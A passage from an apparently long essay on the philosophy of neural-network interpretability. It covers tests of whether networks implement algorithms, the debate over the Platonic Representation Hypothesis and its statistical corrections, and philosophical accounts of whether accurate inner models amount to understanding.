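- For circle, star, moon, moon, the left pair doesn't match and the right pair does, so the answer is again "no".

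We run the algorithm on the first input but replace its result for the left pair with the result from the second input. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes". We then do the same in the network, copying the numbers that supposedly hold the result for the left pair from the second input's run into the first's. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", it agrees with the algorithm. We repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often they agree.

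It is hard to know which numbers to copy, because a network rarely stores a result in one unit. Researchers therefore apply a reversible mapping to all the numbers in a layer, copy some of the mapped numbers, and then reverse the mapping. A computer program searches for the mapping that makes the network's output match the algorithm's most often.

### Any network can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this standard is uninformative if it allows every reversible mapping. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some reversible mapping will make them agree perfectly, under a few conditions that ordinary networks probably come close to meeting. The most important conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for each answer, every layer has at least one possible state that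 leads to it.

The reason is roughly that if no information is lost, every input has its own internal state, so the mapping can work like a table that lists the result of each of the algorithm's steps for each state. After we copy a result from one run to the other, the mapping has to turn the combination back into an internal state, and we can define it to give one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The agreement with the algorithm then comes from the mapping, and we have learned nothing about how the network solves the task. This is Newman's objection again, and adding interventions doesn't by itself answer it.

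Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They gave language models sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated mapping, it perfectly matched language models with random weights, and it also matched small models that never learned the task.

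When the mapping could only rotate or reflect the internal states, the match was poor at first and became nearly perfect only as the largest model learned the task. This suggests that simple mappings reveal something about the network. But Sutter and colleagues couldn't find a principled reason for this restriction, and even with these simple mappings, the rate of agreement with the algorithm was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. A simple mapping will also miss any result that the network stores in a more complicated way.

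Whether a mapping counts as simple also depends on which quantity we look for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, can be read directly from this unit, but recovering the distance itself takes a complicated mapping. Similarly, Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked complicated until someone looked for "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

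Another safeguard is to test the mapping on cases it wasn't fitted to. Sutter and colleagues fitted a complicated mapping to sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. A mapping that had found a real step of the network's calculation should have worked for any names the network can handle.

By these standards, the evidence from Othello-GPT is strong. Nanda and colleagues needed only 192 fixed lists of numbers, one for each of the three possible states of each square. With these lists they changed the network's predictions correctly in 1,000 test positions, so the lists are very unlikely to be a disguised table of answers.

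### Whether people could understand the algorithm

Someone has to think of an algorithm before anyone can test a network for it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, depends on an unproved assumption. This assumption, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that when a network has learned an algorithm that works on new cases, people can understand that algorithm.

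Some researchers want an explanation of a network to match what happens in each layer as well as give the correct outputs. For example, the clock method of adding hours gives the same sums as a network that uses the pizza method, but it would be the wrong explanation of that network because the intermediate steps differ.

Their optimism has some basis. A network that works on new cases has to exploit regularities, so a description of what it does should be shorter than a list of all its inputs and outputs. But a short description can still be incomprehensible, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves give zip files as an example. In Othello-GPT, each local rule is easy to understand, but hundreds of rules that overlap and correct one another are much harder to follow. If the assumption fails for a scientific model, we face Boge's Actually Smart Hans Problem, in which the network relies on something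 real that nobody has a concept for.

### How far the evidence goes for large models

Researchers can reasonably conclude that a network uses a structure if they change its internal states through a simple mapping and its outputs change as the target's relations require. This should also work on cases they didn't use to find the mapping, and fail on an untrained network. They also need to remove the structure and measure how much worse the predictions become, because a network may respond to an edit and still get most of its answers in another way, as Othello-GPT perhaps does late in the game.

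Most evidence that comes close to this is from small networks. Othello-GPT has 25 million weights, and its researchers could calculate the correct board and the legal moves for every test. For larger models, much of the evidence still comes from probes, and some of it is weak. For example, Chen and colleagues read users' age, gender, education and social status from the internal states of a chat version of Llama 2 with 94 to 98% accuracy, but Garg found that a simple count of words and phrases in the conversations does about as well.

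In a more encouraging result, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to recognise true statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, and the same probes then recognised correct translations from Spanish with 97% accuracy. A probe that relied only on wording would have done no better than chance. But Garg's method measures only what we can read from the model, so we would still need interventions to find out whether the model uses that information.

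The evidence for scientific models is also partial. Garg used a probe to test whether scGPT's internal states reflect how much a gene's activity varies between cells, apart from measurement noise. Simple facts about the measurements predicted this variation with an R² of 0.60 on one data set and 0.13 on another. The probe reached 0.81 and 0.57, closing a similar share of the remaining gap in both, 57% and 52%.

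A similar test might be possible for a weather model. Researchers could look for a simple mapping from the model's internal states to the humidity over a region, then change those states so that the mapping gives a higher humidity. They could compare the new forecast with that of a physics-based model that starts from the same moister air. If rain increased in the same places and by similar amounts in both forecasts, this would be much better evidence that the weather model uses the humidity than merely being able to read it from the internal states.

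## Does agreement between separately trained networks point to a shared reality?

For most scientific models, nobody knows what law the network should have found, so researchers can't check its internal states against that law as they did with planetary orbits. But they can compare it with other networks. If several separately trained networks arrange their internal states in the same way, that arrangement may come from the system they all model.

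*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks' internal states are becoming more alike as the networks get larger and better, even when one has seen only pictures and another only text. The proposed explanation is that they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on the wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover what casts them.

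### Counting shared neighbours

We can compare two networks by checking whether they place the same inputs close together. We can't compare their internal numbers directly, because one network may describe each input with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and there is no predefined match between them.

Suppose a collection of captioned photographs includes one of a dog on a beach. In an image network, the two photographs nearest to it might be of a dog in the snow and an empty beach. In a language model, the two captions nearest to its caption might be those for the dog in the snow and a dog on a sofa. The networks share one neighbour out of two, so this photograph scores 0.5. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all the photographs.

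Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours two networks had in common. Two unrelated networks would share 10/1,023 on average, or about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with image networks, but the score only reached 0.16. That is about sixteen times the chance level, but more than eight of every ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether those differences are noise or real disagreement.

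They also compared 78 image networks with one another. The networks that did well on many visual tasks represented images more similarly than the weak ones did. Good performance alone doesn't guarantee this, because even networks with identical outputs can differ in which inputs they place close together.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of this agreement. The first is that each new task rules out some internal arrangements. A network can tell cats from dogs without representing the background, but it needs the background if it also has to name the place. The second is that larger networks can compute more functions, so if there is a best arrangement, they are more likely to get close to it, while small networks end up with different compromises. The third is that networks tend toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows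 with size. Large networks should therefore end up with similar arrangements out of the many that would work.

These causes could all make networks more alike without making them more like the world. To connect the two, Huh and colleagues prove a result about an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one word. Their networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. After ideal training, the dot product of the lists for a and b is

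log [P(a and b close together) / (P(a)·P(b))] + a constant

Suppose seagulls make up 2% of all events but 8% of the events close to a wave. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.39. Since each event has one picture and one word, pictures of seagulls appear near pictures of waves exactly as often as the two words do. The image network and the text network therefore learn the same similarities, apart from the constant.

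Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't strictly apply to real captions, which leave out most of what is in a photograph. Even in the proof's idealised world, the networks converge only on how often things occur together. They could do this without learning which of two things causes the other. Van Fraassen could also accept the result without believing in anything unobservable.

### Correcting for chance

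Some measures of similarity between networks compare how the networks arrange all the inputs relative to one another, not just each input's neighbours. The best known, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' tables of similarities between every pair of inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large networks can score highly on such measures by chance. If two networks represent each input as a very long list of random numbers, hardly any two inputs look similar, so in each network's table, every input is similar only to itself. The two tables then match even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons, while networks with 40 and 24 layers allow 960, so the larger pair's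 best match will tend to be higher even if all the matches are accidental.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, found the best match again, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They then converted each real score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), or to zero if it was below the threshold. For example, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

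Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of an image network and a language model. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the shared-neighbours score and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that the overall arrangement is converging. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

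Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, but the correction uses a threshold close to the highest chance level in any layer. Suppose the best match is 0.5 in a layer with a chance level of 0.1, and another layer has a chance level of 0.4. The corrected score is about 0.17, whereas comparing the match with chance in its own layer would give about 0.44.

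The table gives the correlation between CKA and the size of the language model in four families, using the best match over all layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared only the middle layers, or only the last ones, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. This is the best technical defence of the original hypothesis, but it isn't very strong evidence. Two of the families had only three model sizes, and three scores will rise in order by chance one time in six. The results also depended on how the researchers scaled the internal states beforehand. With another common scaling method, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. So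 convergence in the overall arrangement is still an open question, and even the trend in shared neighbours may be less secure than Gröger and colleagues suggest.

### Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are

Unlike CKA, counting shared neighbours looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these two differences matters.

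They needed a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. For each network, they therefore joined the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees had in common. Larger models generally shared more links, and all 204 pairs shared more than expected by chance.

Next they gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length:

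weight = e^(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks, adjusted for overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. They did the same for shared neighbours.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

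The last row is less dramatic than it looks, because at that setting a difference of only 1% already cuts a link's weight by almost two thirds. The other rows are roughly what we would expect if the two lengths typically differed by 10 to 20%. More importantly, the advantage of larger models faded as the test became stricter, though scores close to zero leave little room for differences between models.

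You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the inputs are. Shi et al. doubt the global part. The shortest tree connecting all the inputs always links each one to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise we could add that link and remove a longer one. In their tests, about 88% of the links shared between networks' trees were of this kind, so agreement between trees mostly reflects agreement about nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of networks, but showed no clear trend with network size.

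### Larger collections of images

The nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be almost any vehicle in a collection of 1,024 images. With millions to choose from, an image network might find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

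Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the test itself, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues also found that the score stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead. But they had a good control in pairs of the same kind of network. Pairs of language models, and pairs of image networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Each kind of network therefore makes fine distinctions consistently, but the two kinds make different ones. More detailed captions brought the two kinds closer, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

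The original trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, although better at reasoning, were less similar to image networks than the trend predicted.

### Molecules, materials and the effects of actions

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters, and others take the positions of its atoms. The more accurately a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its internal states resembled those of the best model.

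The string and position models were also more alike than image networks and language models are. The test used small molecules close to their lowest-energy shape, so the string already contained most of the relevant information, which makes the similarity less surprising.

When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models molecules very unlike the materials most of them had trained on, nearly all the models produced similar internal states that contained little information. By global measures, the models' internal states were more alike for these molecules than for familiar materials, even though models tend to make larger errors on unfamiliar structures. Models can agree because they fail in the same way, so agreement is evidence of accuracy only where we have other reasons to think the models are working.

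In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict the effects of actions, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object. Each model consists of an existing image network and a six-layer predictor trained on top of it. During training, predictors attached to different transformers generally became more alike. A predictor attached to a convolutional network, which processes images differently, did not clearly become more like the others.

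They then joined the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another, with a small trained adapter in between. The combined models succeeded in 72 to 90% of attempts at the maze, but in only 0 to 64% at a harder task with a wall. This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the later layers have to use what the early ones produce. But the adapter may do some of the computation itself, as a powerful probe can. The predictors also had the same design and learned from the same simulated tasks, so we should expect some resemblance.

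### Independent witnesses

People used agreement as an argument for realism long before neural networks. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin listed about a dozen ways to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky and radioactivity, and all gave results between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. It would be very strange for such different methods to agree if there were no molecules to count. Perrin's argument persuaded many scientists that atoms exist.

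The strength of this argument depends on how independent the networks are. Suppose that a network has a 90% chance of learning a certain structure if the structure is real, and a 10% chance if it is not. If three independent networks all learn it, the odds that it is real are multiplied by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that something the networks have in common, such as their training data, makes them all learn this structure whether or not it is real. The odds are then multiplied by only about 15. Adding more networks can't raise the multiplier above 20, because there is always at least a 5% chance that they would all learn the structure even if it were not real.

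*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues' correction doesn't rule out this explanation. It shuffles the captions to estimate how similar two networks would look on unrelated inputs, but doesn't measure how similar two untrained networks would look on the same inputs. Still, training could add real agreement even though the score falls, by replacing an uninformative similarity with a smaller but more informative one.

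Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that networks trained on different kinds of data share a structure, but deny that this shows the networks have reached a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the algorithms that turn data into lists of numbers, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth that affect all our data.

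In one example, Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from how often they occur together in images, and separately from how words occur together in text. Both methods gave roughly the same layout as human colour perception. But camera makers choose colour filters to suit human eyes, and people name the colours they can see, so the agreement reflects human vision as well as light. A bee, which sees ultraviolet light, would need a different layout.

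The best reply for defenders of the hypothesis is that a network trained only on images has had no text to learn from. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues matched images to their categories without any paired examples, using only the similarities within each network. They classified 51.1% of the images in a ten-category collection correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Shared training examples can't explain this, because the images and the text are connected only through the things they depict and the people who recorded them. People may photograph some things more often than others, but they don't decide which things look alike, such as dogs and wolves.

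Agreement between separately trained networks is a good reason to think they have captured something outside themselves. It is a weaker reason to think they have captured the world as it is independent of human interests, because people took the photographs, wrote the text and chose both for training.

Networks don't have to be completely independent for their agreement to count, as long as what they share could not easily have produced the agreement without the target. Perrin's methods, for example, all relied on some of the same physics. We could train one weather model on satellite measurements and another, with a different design, on ground station readings. Two models trained on ERA5 would be a poorer test, since both could learn any errors it contains. Similarly, we could compare a model trained on simulated molecular energies with one trained on laboratory measurements.

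We would also want the two networks to be more alike than untrained networks of the same designs, and more alike where both predict correctly than where both are wrong. If they were just as alike where both are wrong, the target would probably not explain the resemblance.

### What the shared states stand for

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what the networks are converging on. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that similarity measures can't settle that question.

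They rely on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but sometimes also when they see a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and is mistaken when a horse causes it. But if only causes matter, it could just as well represent "dog, or horse in poor light", and then there is no mistake. If two networks both have such a state, they agree perfectly, but we can't tell from their agreement which of the two it represents.

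Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, and how this helps it succeed at a task. If a later layer uses the state to predict barking, for example, we have more reason to call the horse a mistake. Finding this out would require experiments like the edits to Othello-GPT, as well as comparisons between networks.

They also cite Gröger and colleagues' results as a practical example of Fodor's problem. That seems wrong, since those results are about similarity that arises by chance, and Fodor's problem would remain even if two networks matched exactly and the match was not due to chance.

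Defenders can avoid the problem by claiming less. They could say, like Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel, that the networks contain quasi-representations, which match the target whether or not they are about it. Landau and Keren allow a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. They object to inferring a single underlying reality from this convergence.

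### Whether this favours structural realism

Structural realists might welcome the finding that separately trained networks are more alike in which inputs they represent as related than in their exact numbers. This similarity might seem comparable to the survival of Fresnel's equations in Maxwell's theory.

But distances are relations too. If two networks both place a dog closer to a wolf than to a drain but differ on how much closer, they share only part of the structure, and structural realism doesn't predict which part they should share. All these measures also compare only relations, because the networks' individual numbers have no common meaning. The measures couldn't have detected agreement about the nature of things even if there were any, so the results can't favour structural realism over the view that successful models capture more than relations.

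Structural realists could still hope that the networks have the same arrangement on different scales, as two maps can show the same towns when one stretches long distances. Shi and colleagues tested this for image networks and language models, allowing first for a simple change of scale and then for any stretching that keeps distances in the same order. In a typical pair, allowing the second kind of stretching explained only about 0.1% of the difference or less. So the networks also differ in which distances are longer. Fresnel's equations survived intact, whereas an image network and a language model share a rough sorting of things into kinds but differ in much of the detail.

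## What an accurate inner model would show about understanding

Suppose researchers showed that a network's internal states mirror its target in detail, and that the network uses those states to make its predictions. Some people would conclude that the network understands the target, and others would say it is still only calculating. They could disagree even if they agreed about every experiment, because they have different ideas of what understanding requires besides an accurate inner model.

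This problem already arose with Kelvin's tide-predicting machine. Anyone who denies that the machine understands even the timing of the tides has to explain what it lacks.

### What might be missing

One answer is that nothing is missing, because understanding might just be a reliable ability to get new cases right by using a model of them. An athlete who nearly always catches the ball understands something about how balls move, even if she knows no physics. On this view, the machine understands the timing of the tides but hardly anything else.

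Many philosophers think that understanding also requires a grasp of how facts depend on one another. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* lists six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills requires of someone who understands why something is so. If you understand that water boils at about 90 °C on a high mountain because the air pressure is low, you can follow this explanation and give it in your own words. You can infer the low boiling point from the low pressure, and you expect water to boil above 100 °C in a pressure cooker, where the pressure is high. You can also reason backwards from the boiling point to the pressure in both cases.

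AlphaFold 2 fails at the first two abilities because it has no language, while a language model can easily produce explanations in new words. Hills's list therefore partly measures the ability to use language. Questions about other circumstances are a fairer test. In the Brain Inspired podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, the philosopher de Regt describes a benchmark that includes such questions, but he hesitates to call good answers real understanding.

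On a more demanding view, understanding means explaining many facts by a few general principles. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) compares three students preparing for an arithmetic test. The first memorises individual sums. The second learns to line up the digits and carry, which works for any two numbers. The third also knows why carrying works, for example that twelve ones make one ten and two ones. Each understands addition better than the one before, although all three might get full marks.

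The two remaining answers are that a system understands only if its symbols are connected to the world, and that it understands only if it is conscious. A famous thought experiment motivates each answer.

### The octopus and the telegraph cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, and it manages small talk quite well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

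Current language models give sensible advice about bears and sticks because people have written a lot about both. Bender and Koller can deny that this refutes their argument. They take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve, and text contains only the words.

The best reply is that a system that has learned enough structure needs very few connections to the world. Suppose a map shows fifty towns with every distance correct but no names. Someone who is told which dots are Lisbon, Paris and Berlin can work out where all the others are. Similarly, a model that had learned from text how things are related might need only a few pictures or measurements to connect its internal states to those things. Bender and Koller accept that data other than text could help.

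How well this works depends on how much structure the model has learned. Image networks and language models match only roughly in which things they represent as similar, so a few connections might leave much unsettled. The octopus is also a poor comparison for AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, which learned mostly from measurements rather than from what people wrote about proteins or the weather.

### The Chinese room

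In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an enormous English rule-book, which tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. His replies are so good that Chinese speakers outside think he understands Chinese. But the man doesn't understand a word, and Searle concludes that a computer wouldn't either, since it also only follows rules for handling symbols.

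*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn's other paper on the subject, mentions the common reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the man and the book together might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

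But the man may not be the one who would have to understand. Suppose we ask him in English whether he likes jazz, and he says yes. When we ask in Chinese, he follows the rules and writes that he can't stand it. The Chinese answers express tastes and memories that aren't his. Defenders of the reply say that his brain now supports a second mind that he has no access to. This may sound far-fetched, but it means Searle can't settle the matter just by asking the man.

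The contents of the book matter too. If it were a list of every possible conversation, few people would credit anything with understanding. If following its rules involved keeping track of who had said what and working out the consequences, it would be much less obvious that understanding was absent.

Searle's stated argument is about meaning, but much of its force comes from imagining what it is like to be the man, who has no experience of understanding. Such experiences are a poor guide to whether someone understands. Beisbart cites J. D. Trout's warning that people have gotten a satisfying sense of understanding from explanations that we now think explain very little. Understanding also doesn't seem to require consciousness at every moment, since a chemist still understands chemistry during dreamless sleep. A follower of Searle can answer that she could think about it consciously when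 she woke up, and that a machine that is never conscious is different.

Consciousness is not enough for understanding, because someone can be aware of hearing Chinese without understanding any of it. Even if we learned that a network was conscious, we would still have to find out what it understood. And if an accurate inner model gives a network some kind of understanding, it doesn't follow that the network has experiences.

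### Freeborn's four conditions

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* sets consciousness aside and defines what Freeborn calls systematic understanding. A system understands a property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target, where "adequate" means good enough for the system's purposes.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
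3. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model's parts to the target's.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

One of his examples is a physics student who predicts how a sample of barium-137m decays. Her model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, in which N falls at a rate proportional to N itself. Under the bridge principles, N is the number of barium-137m nuclei left in the sample, t is the time on the laboratory clock and λ comes from the measured half-life, about 2.6 minutes. She can predict that in one half-life 8,000 nuclei will become about 4,000 and 600 will become about 300. A table of counts from one earlier sample would not cover both cases.

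Freeborn suggests two tests for memorising. If we change something irrelevant, such as the background of a photograph, the system's prediction should stay about the same. And a description of its method should not grow in step with the number of training examples.

The bridge principles must be in place before anyone uses the system, and they must operate automatically. A researcher who trains a probe afterwards may discover what a network contains, but this does not give the network any understanding. So the system that understands often includes more than the network. For a weather model, it would also include the programs that turn measurements into inputs and outputs into forecasts.

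Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position by filling the gaps between his observations, which Freeborn counts as very limited understanding. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force. Gauss went further by treating gravity as a field that spreads out evenly from a point. The area of a sphere is 4πr², so at twice the distance the field is spread over four times the area and the force falls to a quarter.

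### Whether current systems meet them

Freeborn thinks that current networks often meet the four conditions. In one experiment, he trained a network with 4,481 weights on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut shape. Each point came with a number that is zero on the doughnut's surface and non-zero elsewhere. The training data had no labels for holes, but the surface that the network learned has exactly one, like a doughnut. In another experiment, a network with Kepler's assumptions built in used some of Brahe's observations to estimate the eccentricity of Mars's orbit, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. Its estimate was 0.096, and the modern figure is about 0.093. Freeborn also counts Othello-GPT as meeting the conditions, whose internal representation of the board affects its moves.

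Freeborn's judgment of the doughnut case seems generous. The network cannot output the number of holes, so he used a separate program to extract the surface and count them. He describes that program in one place as part of the system and in another as the investigator's tool. The system meets his fourth condition only if the program is part of it.

Kelvin's machine also seems to meet the conditions for understanding the timing of the tides, at least once its operators have set the cranks. Freeborn calls his account deliberately thin and doesn't claim that it captures what people ordinarily mean by understanding. Anyone who thinks it absurd to say that the machine understands tides can reasonably ask for further conditions, but that objection is no reason to doubt the experiments on what networks contain.

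Freeborn thinks networks usually fall short of an ideal of scientific understanding, a view he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. Under this ideal, scientists explain a phenomenon by deriving it from something more basic, in symbols other people can check, and they use the same few principles for many phenomena. Networks typically do none of this. They contain many pieces that each work in a limited range of cases, and their internal numbers seldom correspond to the quantities scientists would choose.

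He describes the lack of unity with a term from Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the rest. "Copper conducts electricity and snails have shells" is monstrous. Newton's theory isn't, because observations of the planets support what it implies about cannonballs.

People rarely meet the ideal either. A physicist who catches a ball isn't solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon. Freeborn still counts her skill as real understanding, so he can't deny that networks understand merely because their understanding is fragmented.

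### Why the pieces don't join up

In his second paper, Freeborn argues that fragmented understanding is the default. A large network can fit its data in many ways, and most of them are patchworks. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to reach a patchwork before it reaches a general rule. Once the patchwork gives the right answers, the loss is low and further training changes the network little.

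His main example of unification is addition on a clock face, this time with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and he trained a network on 60% of them. It soon got nearly all of these right but did badly on the other 40%. After much longer training, its accuracy on them rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this grokking. Earlier work had found that similar networks end up using the clock method for every sum.

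Freeborn attributes the change partly to weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

total loss = error + c × (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose c is 0.001 and two sets of weights both give almost zero error. If the squared weights add up to 5,000 for the set that memorises the sums and 1,000 for the set that uses the general method, the total losses are about 5 and 1. Training can therefore keep improving the network after it has learned every example. The other condition is that the subject must have a simple rule for the network to find. Freeborn concludes that unified understanding is possible, but only under conditions like these.

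Freeborn contrasts this with the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied in 2025, which did arithmetic with what the researchers called a "bag of heuristics", such as units that respond when a number falls within a certain range. He attributes this to next-word prediction, which puts no special pressure on a model to find the rules of arithmetic, and to the way the models split numbers into pieces, which hides the numbers' structure.

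This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The language models differed from the clock network in size, training data and task as well as in the conditions Freeborn mentions. Weight decay also isn't always necessary, since Thilak and colleagues saw grokking without it in 2022. Freeborn allows that there may be other conditions. He argues that "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork", so making a network bigger won't be enough.

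### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, and running either one on every point produces the same picture of a skull.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen pictures and chose which to use as parents for the next generation, and didn't have to aim for a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained the second network in the usual way to copy the first network's picture.

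Because the networks have so few inputs, we can draw the activity of each unit as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from an early layer, and particular units correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network is a jumble, and the halves don't match until the last layer. When we change one weight at a time, some weights in the Picbreeder network open the mouth or make the skull wink, while all of those in the trained network produce meaningless distortions.

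Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. The researchers suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes those models worse at learning and at creating new things.

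The two skull networks are a clearer case than most of Freeborn's, because no test of their outputs could tell them apart. If the first network understands that skulls are symmetrical and the second doesn't, understanding requires more than giving correct answers. Someone who takes understanding to be a reliable ability can still explain the difference, because the first network could probably draw a new skull more easily.

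But these are tiny networks, and each draws only one picture. People chose the Picbreeder images over many generations, which may have favoured networks whose pictures change in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues also begin with old evidence about language models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They point out that such mistakes can disappear in larger models while the internal problem remains. This is possible, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test.

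Kumar and colleagues mainly blame training a network towards a single fixed goal. But the clock network was also trained that way, and it still learned a unified method. Freeborn's explanation therefore explains the two cases together better, although he was writing with the clock network in mind.

### Three levels of understanding in language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, treats understanding as grasping connections. It distinguishes three levels of understanding in language models and gives evidence for each from the models' internal states.

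The lowest level is conceptual understanding, where a model connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Such models seem to store more features than they have units, so each unit contributes to many features. Researchers at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to rewrite the model's activity as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. One entry became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages and for pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held this entry at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

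This is good evidence that the feature can affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence about how the model normally uses it, because a value ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use. A more informative test would be to erase the feature and check whether the model could no longer say where the Golden Gate Bridge is but could still answer questions about other bridges.

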